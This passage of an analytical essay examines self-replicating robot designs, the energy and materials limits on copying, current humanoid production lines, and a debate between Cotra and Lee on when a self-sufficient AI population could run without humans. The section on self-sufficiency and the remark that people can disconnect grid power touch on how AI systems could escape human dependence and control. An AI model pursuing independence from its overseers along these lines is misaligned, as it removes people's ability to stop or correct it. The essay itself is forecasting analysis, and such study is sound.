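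Metzger and colleagues report that NASA and its partners have tested some of the steps on the slopes of Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii, using digging machines and basic plants for extracting oxygen from soil. These tests are useful evidence for the first stage of the process, but they are far from demonstrating a refinery that makes printable alloys, and further still from demonstrating the chip factory of generation five.

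### A small probe that carries its own electronics

*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a more modest machine, a spacecraft of under 100 kilograms designed to copy only part of itself. It would mine asteroids and print its own mechanical parts, but it would carry spare computers, sensors and rolls of solar cells from Earth. Each copy would use up one set of these spares.

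The probe would print with "metal clay", a paste of metal powder in an organic binder. Heating a finished part burns off the binder and fuses the powder. Borgue and Hein chose this method over laser printing because its printer weighs about 5 kilograms, compared with more than 100 for a laser machine. Metal-rich asteroids could supply the powder, but the binder would have to come from carbon-rich ones, so a probe might have to visit both kinds. The equipment for mining and processing the material weighs about 40 kilograms, eight times as much as the printer.

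Borgue and Hein estimate that the probe could replicate roughly 70 percent of its mass, 47 kilograms out of 70. This looks too high, because the 47 kilograms include all of the mining and printing equipment, even though their design brings that equipment's wiring, circuits and electrical actuator parts from Earth.

Even if a probe can replicate 70 percent of its mass, copying it saves little launch mass. Each copy still needs more than 20 kilograms of parts from Earth, while a conventional probe without the mining and printing equipment would weigh about 25 kilograms. Borgue and Hein calculate that launch costs would break even after about 17 copies, or 7 if the probe could replicate 75 percent of its mass. They leave out development costs, which would probably raise the number of copies needed to break even.

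### Three thousand spiders

*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) goes furthest in avoiding the difficult materials. In its plan, a single rocket delivers a base station, four walking robots called spiders and a stock of vitamins (parts the robots can't make themselves) to an asteroid about five kilometres across. In a simulation, the spiders multiply to about 3,000, build over 23,500 other machines and turn the asteroid into the frame of a space station in 12 years.

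The design mostly avoids refining. Stony asteroids consist largely of oxides, and Jensen proposes melting these into glass tiles instead of separating out the metals, since glass made without water can be very strong. A spider needs 13 tiles for its body, plus six connectors, eight solar cells and one electromechanical unit from Earth. The other machines, called helpers, include trucks, rock crushers and tile makers. Clock springs and simple heat engines power them, and gears and cams control them, because such parts can be made from impure material to an accuracy of about a millimetre.

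Jensen estimates that 95 to 99 percent of the material in the spiders and helpers would be local. The rocket brings enough vitamins (imported parts) for 3,000 spiders, after which spider production stops. Jensen describes this as 100 percent closure until the vitamins run out. That uses the term loosely, since by that standard any machine has full closure while its imported parts last.

The simulation also shows how easily feedstock can become the bottleneck. The base station produces seven tiles an hour, and about 100 spiders are enough to keep it busy, with 34 digging and 66 assembling new spiders. Any more would have no extra tiles to work with. At that rate, making the material for the whole station would take over four million years, so the spiders have to build thousands of helpers to process rock. Likewise, in a workshop on Earth, adding printers or robot arms would not increase output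 if the powder plant was already at full capacity.

### The last few percent

Nobody has built any of these four systems, and their numbers depend on equipment that in many cases does not exist. Three of the designs import the last few percent, mainly electronics, at least at first, because making it would require more equipment and more kinds of material than making everything else.

According to Borgue and Hein's figures, printers that can make solar cells and electronics weigh more than 100 kilograms each. Adding one would more than double the mass of the probe, and the probe would have to copy that printer too. In Metzger and colleagues' plan, generation three has to make 80 tonnes of construction equipment so that generation four can put up dust-free buildings for making electronics. That equipment, not counting the chipmaking machines, has about ten times the mass of the first set of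 machines.

The 1980 study suggests the opposite. Metzger and colleagues write that it did not attempt full closure, but Freitas, who worked on it, and Merkle say that full closure of materials and parts was the goal, and that the seed included a chip plant of only 7 tonnes. If that estimate were right, the equipment for making the hardest components would be just 7 percent of the factory's mass. But the estimate dates from a time when chips were far simpler, and nobody has tested it by designing the plant in full detail. None of the studies works out everything needed to go from, say, 95 percent closure to 100.

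Importing parts also gets harder as the robots multiply. Metzger and colleagues calculate that if a lunar industry never makes its own chips, the mass of chips it needs launched from Earth grows exponentially with the industry, and within a few decades even these tiny parts cost too much to send. On Earth, delivery costs almost nothing, so there would be much less need to make chips locally.

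## The energy needed to make and run each copy

Even a workshop with plenty of ore, scrap or maize needs energy to refine these materials, form them into feedstock, print parts and assemble them into robots. It also needs energy to run the existing robots and their computers. If the robots supply their own electricity, each copy also needs a new power source, which takes energy to make.

The figures below are in megajoules (MJ) and kilowatt-hours. One kilowatt-hour equals 3.6 MJ, about what a small electric heater uses in an hour.

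### Materials

In his online essay *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has collected figures for the energy needed to produce many materials. A kilogram of steel takes about 13 MJ, common plastics such as polyethylene 28 MJ, copper 37 MJ and aluminium 76 MJ. Copper takes so much partly because miners have to process roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

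Some of these numbers could not fall much, even with better technology. Chemistry sets a minimum energy for removing oxygen from iron or aluminium ore, and the best plants already use only about twice that.

Turning titanium and aluminium alloys into powder for a printer adds between 7 and 32 MJ per kilogram, according to estimates that *Environmental Impact of Additive Manufacturing Processes* (Kellens, Mertens and colleagues, 2017) collected from other researchers.

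### Printing

Printing often takes more energy than making the material. In *Energy consumption of common desktop additive manufacturing technologies*, Hopkins, Jiang and Brooks (2021) printed a small clamp on a cheap desktop machine and measured the printer's power every second. Printing in PLA used about 57 kilojoules per cubic centimetre, or 46 MJ per kilogram. That is about 120 times the 0.38 MJ per kilogram needed in theory to heat and melt the plastic.

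Most of the extra energy went into keeping the bed and nozzle hot. The heated bed, which stops parts from warping, took more than half of the total, the nozzle about a quarter, and the motors, fans and electronics the remaining 19 percent. Insulating the bed and nozzle reduced the total by 23 percent, and leaving the bed unheated reduced it by 56 percent. This fits with RepRap's first design, Darwin, which had a plain fibreboard platform and used about 14 kilojoules per cubic centimetre.

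The energy needed also depends on the printer. Wichniarek and Osiński (2024), in *Assessing Energy Efficiency in Desktop-Size FFF 3D Printers*, printed the same small hook on twelve printers. The most efficient used about 22 MJ per kilogram, little more than half as much as the next best. The electronics accounted for 5 to 56 percent of a printer's consumption. Older industrial plastic printers used much more, from 83 to 1,247 MJ per kilogram in the studies that Kellens and colleagues reviewed.

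For metal, the same review gives 83 to 588 MJ per kilogram for laser melting and 60 to 375 for electron-beam melting. Even the lowest laser figure is more than six times the energy needed to make ordinary steel. The range is wide partly because a machine uses much of its energy whether it is making one part or many. *Parametric investigation, formulation, and benchmarking of energy consumption for the powder bed fusion process* (Kota, Nallagundla and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which filling more of the chamber saved up to a third of the energy per part and turning the part to a different angle saved half.

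Changing the printing process can save far more energy. Monteiro, Carmona-Aparicio and colleagues (2022), in *Energy and material efficiency strategies enabled by metal additive manufacturing*, describe a comparison of two ways to print ten titanium parts of 38 kilograms each. Melting powder with a laser took 70,905 kilowatt-hours, or about 660 MJ per kilogram. Melting wire as it was laid down took 4,423 kilowatt-hours, or about 41 MJ per kilogram. Wire printing is less accurate, but a robot's larger frame pieces could probably tolerate that.

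Kellens and colleagues estimate that printing uses 10 to 100 times as much energy per kilogram as machining or injection moulding. The comparison slightly favours machining, because its figures are per kilogram of material removed, and cutting a complicated part from a block can waste most of the metal. In one case that Monteiro and colleagues cite, milling a small titanium turbine took 27.5 kilowatt-hours and printing it took 41. But the milled turbine started as a block more than seven times its volume, and printing had the lower impact once the researchers included producing the titanium. Steel takes much less energy to produce than titanium, so a workshop would usually do better to cast or cut simple steel parts than to print them.

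### How energy limits the copying time

However fast the robots work, they cannot finish a copy before they have collected enough energy to make it:

t ≥ E ÷ P

Here t is the time to make one copy. E is the energy needed to make the robot, its share of the tools and its power source. P is the power left over after running the existing machines. The formula assumes that P stays constant while the robots build the copy.

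P can be much smaller than the total supply. A workshop that produces 800 watts and uses 800 watts to keep its robots and computers running has no power left to make a copy. Computing alone could easily use that much, because one high-end AI processor with its cooling can draw about a kilowatt. The robots also need power to move. Binder assumes about 1 kilowatt for a field robot that installs equipment as fast as a human crew, though a 20-kilogram robot at a bench would need less.

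Each robot's share of the energy used to make the tools depends on how fast the population is growing. If a printer makes frames for 20 robots before it wears out, each robot accounts for a twentieth of the energy used to make the printer. But if every new robot needs its own printer straight away, each one accounts for all the energy used to make a printer.

### A workshop on solar power

The hypothetical 20-kilogram robot described earlier has 17 kilograms of printed plastic in its frame, limbs and covers. Making that plastic at 28 MJ per kilogram takes 476 MJ, and printing it at 46 MJ per kilogram takes 782 MJ. The total is 1,258 MJ, or about 350 kilowatt-hours, excluding the motors and electronics, which people supply in this example.

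Transport and assembly barely change the total. Carrying 20 kilograms of material 1,000 kilometres takes about 6 MJ at the rate Binder uses. Twenty hours of assembly by a 1-kilowatt robot would take 20 kilowatt-hours, which is included in the workshop's running power in this example.

In a sunny place, a square metre of solar panel can average 40 watts over day and night, or about 350 kilowatt-hours a year. That is enough to make one plastic body a year if nothing else uses the electricity.

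If the workshop has 20 square metres of panels, its average supply is 800 watts. The robot and its computer use 300 watts, which leaves 500 watts for copying. If people provide the panels for the new robot, making its body takes at least 350 kWh ÷ 0.5 kW = 700 hours, or 29 days. A printer like the one Hopkins and colleagues tested would need about 75 days to print 17 kilograms, so the workshop would need three of them before energy became the limit.

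Now suppose the robots also have to make 20 square metres of panels for the copy. Binder states that today's silicon panels take about a year to produce as much energy as their manufacture required. On that basis, the panels cost about 7,000 kilowatt-hours, 20 times as much as the body:

| What the robots make | Energy for one copy | Shortest copying time with 500 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic body only | 350 kWh | 29 days |
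| Steel body only, printed by laser | 490 to 2,990 kWh | 40 days to 8 months |
| Plastic body and silicon panels | 7,350 kWh | 20 months |
| Plastic body and Binder's proposed thin-film power system | 430 kWh | 36 days |

The job takes about a year instead of 20 months if the workshop connects each new panel as soon as it is ready, because the spare power then grows as the work goes on. Making the panels still uses far more energy than anything else, so halving the energy for printing would shorten the job by only a few days.

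The example also understates the energy the robots would need by leaving out the energy to build a panel factory and assuming that no power is lost when it is stored for the night.

### Payback time for panels and batteries

The energy payback time of a power source is the time it takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. If solar panels have a payback time of one year and all their output goes into making more panels, their number could double in about eight months, because the new panels start producing energy before the year is up. It could not double any faster, even with unlimited labour, factories and materials. A robot population that depends on those panels faces the same limit once it has used up any surplus power it started with.

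Silicon panels take a year to repay the energy used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to last about 25 years outdoors. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder works out how short the payback time could be if the panels only had to last one year. His design is a thin plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and rolls out across the ground. Two very thin layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals, generate the electricity. Making the film would take about 4 MJ per square metre, which it would repay in a little over a day.

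The wiring and storage add to this. A system that used its power on the spot and stored some for the night would have a payback time of 4.3 days. Sending the power 1,000 kilometres would raise that to 10.4 days, mainly because of the extra metal in the transmission line.

Nobody has built this system. Binder developed the design with help from the AI model Claude and allowed for decades of engineering progress. Manufacturers do not yet mass-produce the perovskite cells it needs. The robots would also have to replace the film every year, which would matter little while their population doubled every month but would be a constant burden once it stopped growing.

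A battery produces no energy, so the panels must make up the energy used to build it as well as the energy used to build them. Binder chose iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. In his design, each unit of storage capacity takes 3.8 units of energy to make, which is low for a battery. But the battery returns only about 55 percent of the energy that goes in. A workshop that took half its power from such batteries would need about 40 percent more panels.

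Lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90 percent of the energy put into them but need roughly ten times as much material as iron-air batteries for the same storage. The iron-air design depends on a catalyst that Binder assumes will last a full year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. In a reply under *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, he agrees that four hours of battery storage would not be enough for an economy running on solar power, and that batteries can be expensive.

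Robots could avoid batteries by working only in daylight, but it would take more machines to do the same work. Shutting printers down every night would also waste energy, because they would have to warm up again. In one study that Kellens and colleagues cite, a plastic printer used about 60 percent of its energy while warming up.

Binder also calculates how long each of the factories that make the panels must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell would take 16 days, and a factory for silicon power switches would take 151 days. Including the factories and the time to build them, he finds that the energy supply could double in ten days to a month. This limit is for the power system alone, and Binder accepts that robots and chips might take longer because their supply chains are more complicated.

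### Energy as the bottleneck

Binder also calculates payback times from how American industry works today. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The latest set covers 2017. He assumes that robots and computers have replaced all human workers and that factories run at emergency rates. For each industry, he works out how long its equipment would take to produce enough output to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need.

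| Industry | Payback time with today's energy sources | Payback time in an all-electric economy on solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing equipment | 10 days | 10 days |

Binder concludes that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. For solar power, the table supports this strongly. Electricity would take almost 20 times as long to pay back as machine tools, and its payback time alone would limit the whole economy's growth to a rate close to the maximum the model allows. The figure of 572 days, about 19 months, is roughly in line with engineering studies that add up the energy that goes into each part of a power system and get about a year.

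The case is weaker for the present mix of energy sources, because electricity generation takes only a day longer than machine tools. The overall limit comes from all the industries needing each other's products at once, not from any single industry. Binder calculates that completely free energy would raise the economy's maximum growth rate by only about 30 percent, because machine tools and steel would then limit it.

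These results come from an economic model and describe a whole national industry, so they do not give the payback time of a small workshop, which would probably be less efficient. In a related model of the transition in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time and two more years to double again. Power generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment to expand.

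### Where robots could get their power

The easiest choice is grid power. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, the energy for the plastic body costs about $50, compared with $6,000 for the whole robot. An ordinary household socket can supply around 2 kilowatts, enough to make a body every nine days in the example, so printing speed and bought parts would limit the workshop long before energy did. But people run the grid and can disconnect a customer.

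Ready-made solar panels offer more independence. The robots would not have to supply the energy used to make the panels, which can work for decades without fuel. Land would not be a problem at first, since a million robots with 20 square metres each would need only 20 square kilometres of panels. Once the robots ran out of panels to buy or salvage, they would have to make their own, which would be harder because they would need to purify the materials and seal the cells against the weather, as well as print them.

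A diesel generator takes up little space and works at night. Running the 800-watt workshop would take roughly six litres of fuel a day, so a 1,000-litre tank would last more than five months. After that, the robots would need another delivery or their own oil well and refinery.

A wind or water turbine might be the most practical power source that a small workshop could build for itself. A generator is essentially an electric motor running in reverse, so robots that could wind good motor coils could probably make one, and they could cut or print the blades. Binder rules out wind and water for a much larger economy because there is too little of either. For a few hundred robots, the main drawback is that they would have to set up where the wind or a river was reliable.

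## Robots made by a network of factories

NASA's lunar factory, Jensen's spiders and the RepRap printers are all attempts to fit most of what a copy needs into one machine or site. Human industry instead grows as a network of factories, mines and power plants that together produce more of each other, without any of them having to copy itself. A robot population could grow this way too if robots took over the jobs that people do in the network.

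A screw factory buys wire from a steel mill and thread-rolling machines from a toolmaker. The toolmaker buys screws and steel, and the mill buys ore from a mine whose trucks use bearings and motors from other factories. Each of these businesses has almost no closure by itself because it doesn't make the machines it uses. The network as a whole has full closure of parts if its members together make everything that any of them buys.

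A network also lets each machine make parts for many robots. Suppose a grinder for ball bearings weighs 5 tonnes and makes a million bearings a year for ten years. A robot with 40 bearings uses 4 millionths of the grinder's working life, equivalent to about 20 grams of its mass. A compact replicator with its own grinder would have to reproduce all 5 tonnes for every copy. The difference is even larger for chips, since one chip factory can supply millions of robots.

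The disadvantage is that such a network has to be very large. A chip factory that served only a hundred robots would stand idle nearly all the time. The factories may also be on different continents, so the network needs ships, roads and communications, and workers to maintain them. A shortage of one small part can stop a factory that has everything else in stock.

### What printers would make

In a network like this, 3-D printers would mostly make things needed in small numbers. If a forty-year-old pump breaks and its manufacturer has closed, a workshop can print a new impeller from a design file without making a special tool. Engineers can print and test several versions of a gripper in a week. Printers can also make equipment for other processes, such as a sand mould for a single metal casting or a steel mould with curved cooling channels.

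A few complicated shapes are worth printing in large numbers. General Electric, for instance, prints a jet-engine fuel nozzle as one piece instead of joining about 20.

Other processes, though, are better than printing for making most parts in large numbers, because they form the whole shape at once. A moulding machine injects molten plastic into a steel mould and often ejects the finished part within a minute. A stamping press can cut and bend a piece of sheet metal in about a second, and die casting forces molten aluminium into a reusable mould. However, every new shape needs its own expensive tool.

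The hypothetical 20-kilogram robot has 120 printed parts that cost $400 in total. Suppose each part needs a different mould, a mould costs $20,000, and a moulded set of parts costs $100 once the moulds exist. The moulds cost $2.4 million altogether, so the cheaper method depends on how many robots share them:

| Robots made | Printed parts, per robot | Moulded parts, per robot (including moulds) |
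|---|---|---|
| 100 | $400 | $24,100 |
| 1,000 | $400 | $2,500 |
| 8,000 | $400 | $400 |
| 100,000 | $400 | $124 |

Moulding is also faster. A desktop printer would need about 75 days to print one robot's plastic parts, so a factory making 10,000 robots a year would need more than 2,000 printers running day and night. If each part took a minute to mould, three moulding machines would be enough. Printing would become more attractive if the design changed every few weeks, because each change could make some of the moulds useless.

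### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

Several companies are now trying to mass-produce humanoid robots. According to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026), the industry has traditionally built them in small batches with a lot of manual work.

The Chinese robot maker UBTECH opened a plant in the southern city of Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) gives its planned capacity as more than 10,000 humanoids a year, with one leaving the line every ten minutes. Each robot spends much longer than that in the factory, as the Latvian news site MixNews explains, and Global Times' *Robots building robots* reports that each goes through more than four hours of testing. At full speed, at least 24 robots would therefore be in testing at any moment. The line would need about 1,670 hours to make 10,000 robots,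 so the annual figure seems to assume roughly one eight-hour shift per working day.

UBTECH describes the plant as "robots building robots". Two UBTECH models, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, load and unload pallets and carry materials there. The plant makes Cruzr robots, so some of its products help to make more of the same kind. But moving boxes is much easier than connecting wires or fitting a hand. For final assembly, Global Times lists robot arms that can work beside people, rotating worktables, driverless vehicles and power-assist manipulators. These manipulators usually hold a part's weight while a person guides it, which suggests that people do some of the assembly.

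MixNews points out that UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work robots do. Gasgoo reports only that the robots work alongside human staff. Even in a highly automated plant, someone has to set up the workstations, maintain the equipment and deal with faults.

The plant also depends on many other factories for parts. UBTECH's vice president, Pang Jianxin, told Global Times that without China's supply chain, mass-producing complex components would be extremely difficult unless the company gave up its cost advantage. Most of the work that goes into a robot therefore probably happens outside Liuzhou.

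Sales figures give a better idea of UBTECH's present scale. The company sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo, but only 921 of them were full-size. If the Liuzhou robots all count as full-size, the plant at full capacity would make more than five times as many a year as UBTECH was selling. In a post cited in NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026), the company claims to have gone from 1,000 to 10,000 units in under nine months. These figures most likely refer to capacity, since the plant had only just opened.

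A car factory provides clearer evidence that humanoids can do useful production work. MixNews reports that Figure 02, a humanoid from the American company Figure AI, helped make more than 30,000 cars at a BMW plant in South Carolina over ten months in 2025. It picked up metal parts and positioned them for welding. The robot worked at production speed, though it performed only this one operation.

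### XPENG and Tesla

The Chinese carmaker XPENG launched its humanoid production line on 8 September 2026, when its robot IRON walked off the line by itself. The next day, XPENG (2026) announced that it had automated more than 80 percent of the line's core processes and would begin mass production by the end of the year. On 25 November, XPENG (2026) gave a start date of January 2027 and said the line was designed to make one robot every 2.5 minutes at full capacity, which would come to about 210,000 a year if the line never stopped.

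The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret because XPENG does not define a core process. Gluing on a cover and wiring a hand might count as one process each, even if the wiring takes people far longer. The figure also leaves out the factories that supply the parts. Humanoid Guide's *XPeng commissions production line for IRON humanoid robot* points out that one finished robot does not demonstrate volume production. In late November, BGR's *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy* (2026) reported that XPENG had not sold a single humanoid. The first ones will greet customers and explain products in XPENG's shops rather than help build robots.

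In its second-quarter filing, Tesla expected to start producing its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, later in 2026. It had met this first target by 21 October, according to a company post in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). The post describes the robots as the first "production-quality" ones Tesla had built. But Tesla did not say how many it had made, as Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes, and its capacity table listed Fremont as still in its "initial ramp".

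The much larger numbers in the news are targets. Tesla chief executive Elon Musk wants to make 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year, by the end of 2027, but he expects slow growth at first. Tesla is also building a second factory in Texas with a long-term goal of 10 million a year. A report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), mentions about 10,000 components and production details that Tesla still has to get right, and also lists the supply of rare-earth magnets from China as a constraint.

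| Production line | Status | Designed or target rate | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | Opened in September 2026 | More than 10,000 a year | None for the plant |
| XPENG, Guangzhou | Mass production planned for January 2027 | One every 2.5 minutes | One robot at the launch |
| Tesla, Fremont | Production began by October 2026 | 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 | None |

Building Optimus has required new suppliers as well as a new assembly line. On Tesla's second-quarter earnings call, Musk said that no supply chain for the robot existed, so the company had to create one or make the parts itself. By September it had approved three outside companies to mass-produce components, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy" to produce training data.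 Infobae reports that they will do this before starting production work in Tesla's factories.

### A self-sufficient AI population

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, defined what it would mean for the whole network to run without people. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she proposed the idea of a completely self-sufficient AI population. The population includes AI systems, their chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. It is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

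To meet this standard, the AIs would have to repair power plants and buildings just to keep running. They could fit more copies onto existing hardware for a while by making their software more efficient, but then they would need more chips. They would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits on the wafers and build the data centres. As easily accessible supplies ran out, they would need new sources of energy and materials, and eventually new science. Cotra accepts that today's AI systems clearly cannot do all this.

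The definition covers what AI systems and robots are doing as well as what they could do. If an AI could run a power plant through robots but people still ran all the power plants, the AI population might not survive if those people suddenly died. Cotra chose the concept partly because AIs that wiped out humanity before reaching this point would also destroy themselves.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Her main argument is that companies would use the necessary abilities soon after AI systems acquired them. AI developers, chip factories and their equipment suppliers could produce more, at lower cost, by automating their work. She doubts that regulation, company culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years, because the industry is not a heavily regulated consumer business and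 AI companies are already trying to automate their own research. If some suppliers moved too slowly, the AI companies could take over that work. And if the abilities take several more years to arrive, earlier AI systems will already be running much of the industry, so newer ones will be quick to install.

Her post focuses less on when AI systems and robots will acquire these abilities. She discussed this further with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk. Cotra and Lee give very different forecasts. Lee puts the chance of a self-sufficient population within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

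### Hands, brains and repairs

Lee doubts that robots' bodies are good enough. He argues that dancing, though impressive to watch, is fairly easy for a machine because it is mostly a physics problem. Picking up a fragile object is harder because the robot has to apply exactly the right force with far fewer touch sensors than a human hand has. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers may not yet have sensors that can record the touch signals a robot would need to learn from.

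Cotra thinks that robots' brains are the bigger problem, as she believes they were for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots much more useful, and factories already produce thousands of robot bodies a year. Those bodies do not have to copy human ones exactly. Collier noted that self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes, and robot hands might similarly combine several kinds of sensor.

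Manufacturers' statements support both sides. XPENG's latest robot has 21 independent movements in each hand and more than 1,500 touch-sensing points, compared with about 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand. Teslarati reports that the hands are still the hardest part of Optimus to design, which supports Lee. But Musk said on the second-quarter call that no humanoid could yet do general tasks, which reflects limits in software at least as much as in hardware. A skilled person controlling a robot remotely could help separate the two. If that person can wire a motor using the robot's hands, the hands are good enough and the software is the obstacle.

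Lee's second objection is durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He also thinks progress in reliability is hard to predict. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving cars handled about 99 percent of situations correctly, but nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent.

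How much breakdowns matter depends on how long they take to fix. Suppose a robot works for 168 hours, or one week, between breakdowns. If another robot can repair it in 8 hours, repair time equals about 5 percent of working time. If the repair takes 80 hours, it equals almost half. Robots can already do some simple upkeep. According to MixNews, UBTECH claims that its Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes. Replacing a worn elbow motor would be a much better test of robots' ability to make repairs.

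### Knowledge that is not in the manuals

To show how much industry depends on experience, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing, and much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and rarely write down. Many other industries also rely on tacit knowledge.

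Cotra replies that companies would have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on these jobs before the workers disappeared, so the AIs would already have much of the knowledge. She adds that more intelligent AIs could rediscover the rest by reading textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from their mistakes.

Cotra's first reply is convincing for the most valuable jobs in a chip factory. Lee's example involves a sudden loss of all the experts, while Cotra expects AI systems to work alongside them for years first. Her reply is weaker for a small supplier whose only expert on an old machine has never worked with an AI system. The AIs there would have to rely on trial and error, which takes longer when a single experiment occupies a furnace for a week or ruins an expensive batch, and greater intelligence would only partly help.

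### Supply chains and the last one percent

Collier asked how anyone could automate the thousands of suppliers behind a chip factory, many of which have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of this work. She compares it with software, where engineers first wrote separate programs for narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess. Later, a single kind of AI, trained on broad data, learned to write code, answer history questions and hold a conversation at around the same time. If physical work follows the same pattern, nobody will need to design a new machine for each job.

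Lee expects companies to keep buying specialised robots because they are cheaper, tougher and easier to repair. A machine fixed to the factory floor can do most of a job if a person brings it a box of parts. Current production is consistent with his expectation. Chinese factories made 635,056 industrial robots in the first seven months of 2026, according to Global Times, far more than the number of humanoids UBTECH sold in half a year.

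On this view, companies would automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, hire people for the rest and expand the system. The remaining tasks would be spread around the world, so someone would still have to be at a particular mine in Chile or climb a pole to replace a cable. Lee therefore thinks that an AI-run society would need tens of millions of human workers long after robots had taken over most of the work. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did everything else and the AIs told the people what to do through earpieces.

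The number of robots needed matters just as much. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. If Tesla's two factories reached their planned capacity, they would make 11 million a year and take about nine years to make 100 million, even if none wore out. But Cotra speaks of "millions of bodies" for an AI civilisation of reasonable size, and the same factories could make those in less than a year. Neither Lee nor Cotra has a detailed count of the jobs that robots would have to do.

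### Who would pay for the automation

Lee questions whether chip companies would gain much by replacing their remaining workers. The companies would save on salaries, but their factories might not run much faster, and he suspects machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra answers that the larger profit would come from building more chip factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the main Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply, and Collier notes that the United States lacks trained workers for new plants. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but thinks the real shortage may be of experts.

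Cotra has the stronger argument for chips, where demand is high and each factory is worth billions, but it does not extend easily to every supplier. A company will automate a job when a robot costs less than a worker, but it has no reason to replace the last few people if their wages are low and the robots are expensive. A self-sufficient network would have to manage without these people too. Companies could replace them through ordinary business decisions if general-purpose robots became reliable enough, and cheaper than a person, for even the oddest job. If the robots stay expensive, companies that consider only profit could leave the network dependent on people indefinitely.

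### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee agree on many of the signs to watch for over the next two or three years. Cotra would like to see graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids factories make. If general-purpose robotics made no progress, she would push back her forecast for the robot route. She also wants someone to map the whole industry behind AI, from mines to data centres, and count the people it could not do without. She guesses that the number is now in the tens of millions and expects it to fall.

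Lee would pay most attention to how many humanoids companies make, what they can do, and how much they cost to buy and repair. A rapid increase in cheap, reliable humanoids would make him think self-sufficiency was closer, even if their hands were clumsy, because people could redesign equipment with larger knobs. Rapid progress in specialised robots would not persuade him in the same way, and if few humanoids appeared alongside them, he would see that as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would count either kind of robot as progress, as long as machines took over more of the work.

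The factories in Liuzhou, Guangzhou and Fremont could soon provide some of this evidence. If they reach their target rates, production will have grown much as Cotra expects. To satisfy Lee, the companies would also have to publish how long their robots run between repairs. UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work at Liuzhou is done by robots, and that figure would be a small part of the map that Cotra wants.

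### The compact replicator and the network

A compact replicator would need several inventions that do not exist, including a small plant that can purify many different materials, a printer that makes strong motors, and a way to make or replace modern chips without a chip factory. With these inventions, a replicator could start from a single site and would need few outside suppliers. Cotra thinks very advanced AI might achieve this through biology, by designing tiny machines that copy themselves from common elements. Lee suspects such a different technology would take decades to develop.

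A network could use existing mines, refineries and chip factories. It would still need one major invention, a robot that can do unfamiliar jobs reliably, and companies would then have to install such robots almost everywhere. Each step can pay for itself, though, because a factory that automates half its jobs may earn more straight away. Most owners of a printer that makes half its own parts have little reason to copy it, as RepRap's history shows. The network therefore looks like the more plausible route to a robot population that grows without people.

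Printing could make the network somewhat smaller. Thousands of suppliers make parts that the rest of industry needs only a few dozen times a year, and well-equipped shops could print many of these parts instead. The robots would then have fewer factories to run, though they would still need the large ones that make steel, motors and chips.

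## How fast the population could grow

Any robot population, whether it occupies one workshop or a worldwide network of factories, grows only if its members build new robots faster than the old ones break down. Let b be the number of working copies that an average robot adds each year. Let d be the yearly rate at which robots break down for good, so that d = 0.2 means an average working life of five years. If both stay constant, a population that starts with N(0) robots will have this many after t years:

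N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − d)t)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The population doubles every ln 2 ÷ (b − d) years, where ln 2 is about 0.69.

With b = 1.2 and d = 0.2, the population doubles in a little over eight months. If d rises to 0.7, doubling takes nearly 17 months, and if d exceeds 1.2, the population shrinks. Failed copies reduce b. If each robot attempted 1.2 copies a year but only 37 percent of them worked, as in the earlier example with 100 assembly steps, b would be 0.44. With d at 0.2, doubling would then take nearly three years.

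### When an input runs short

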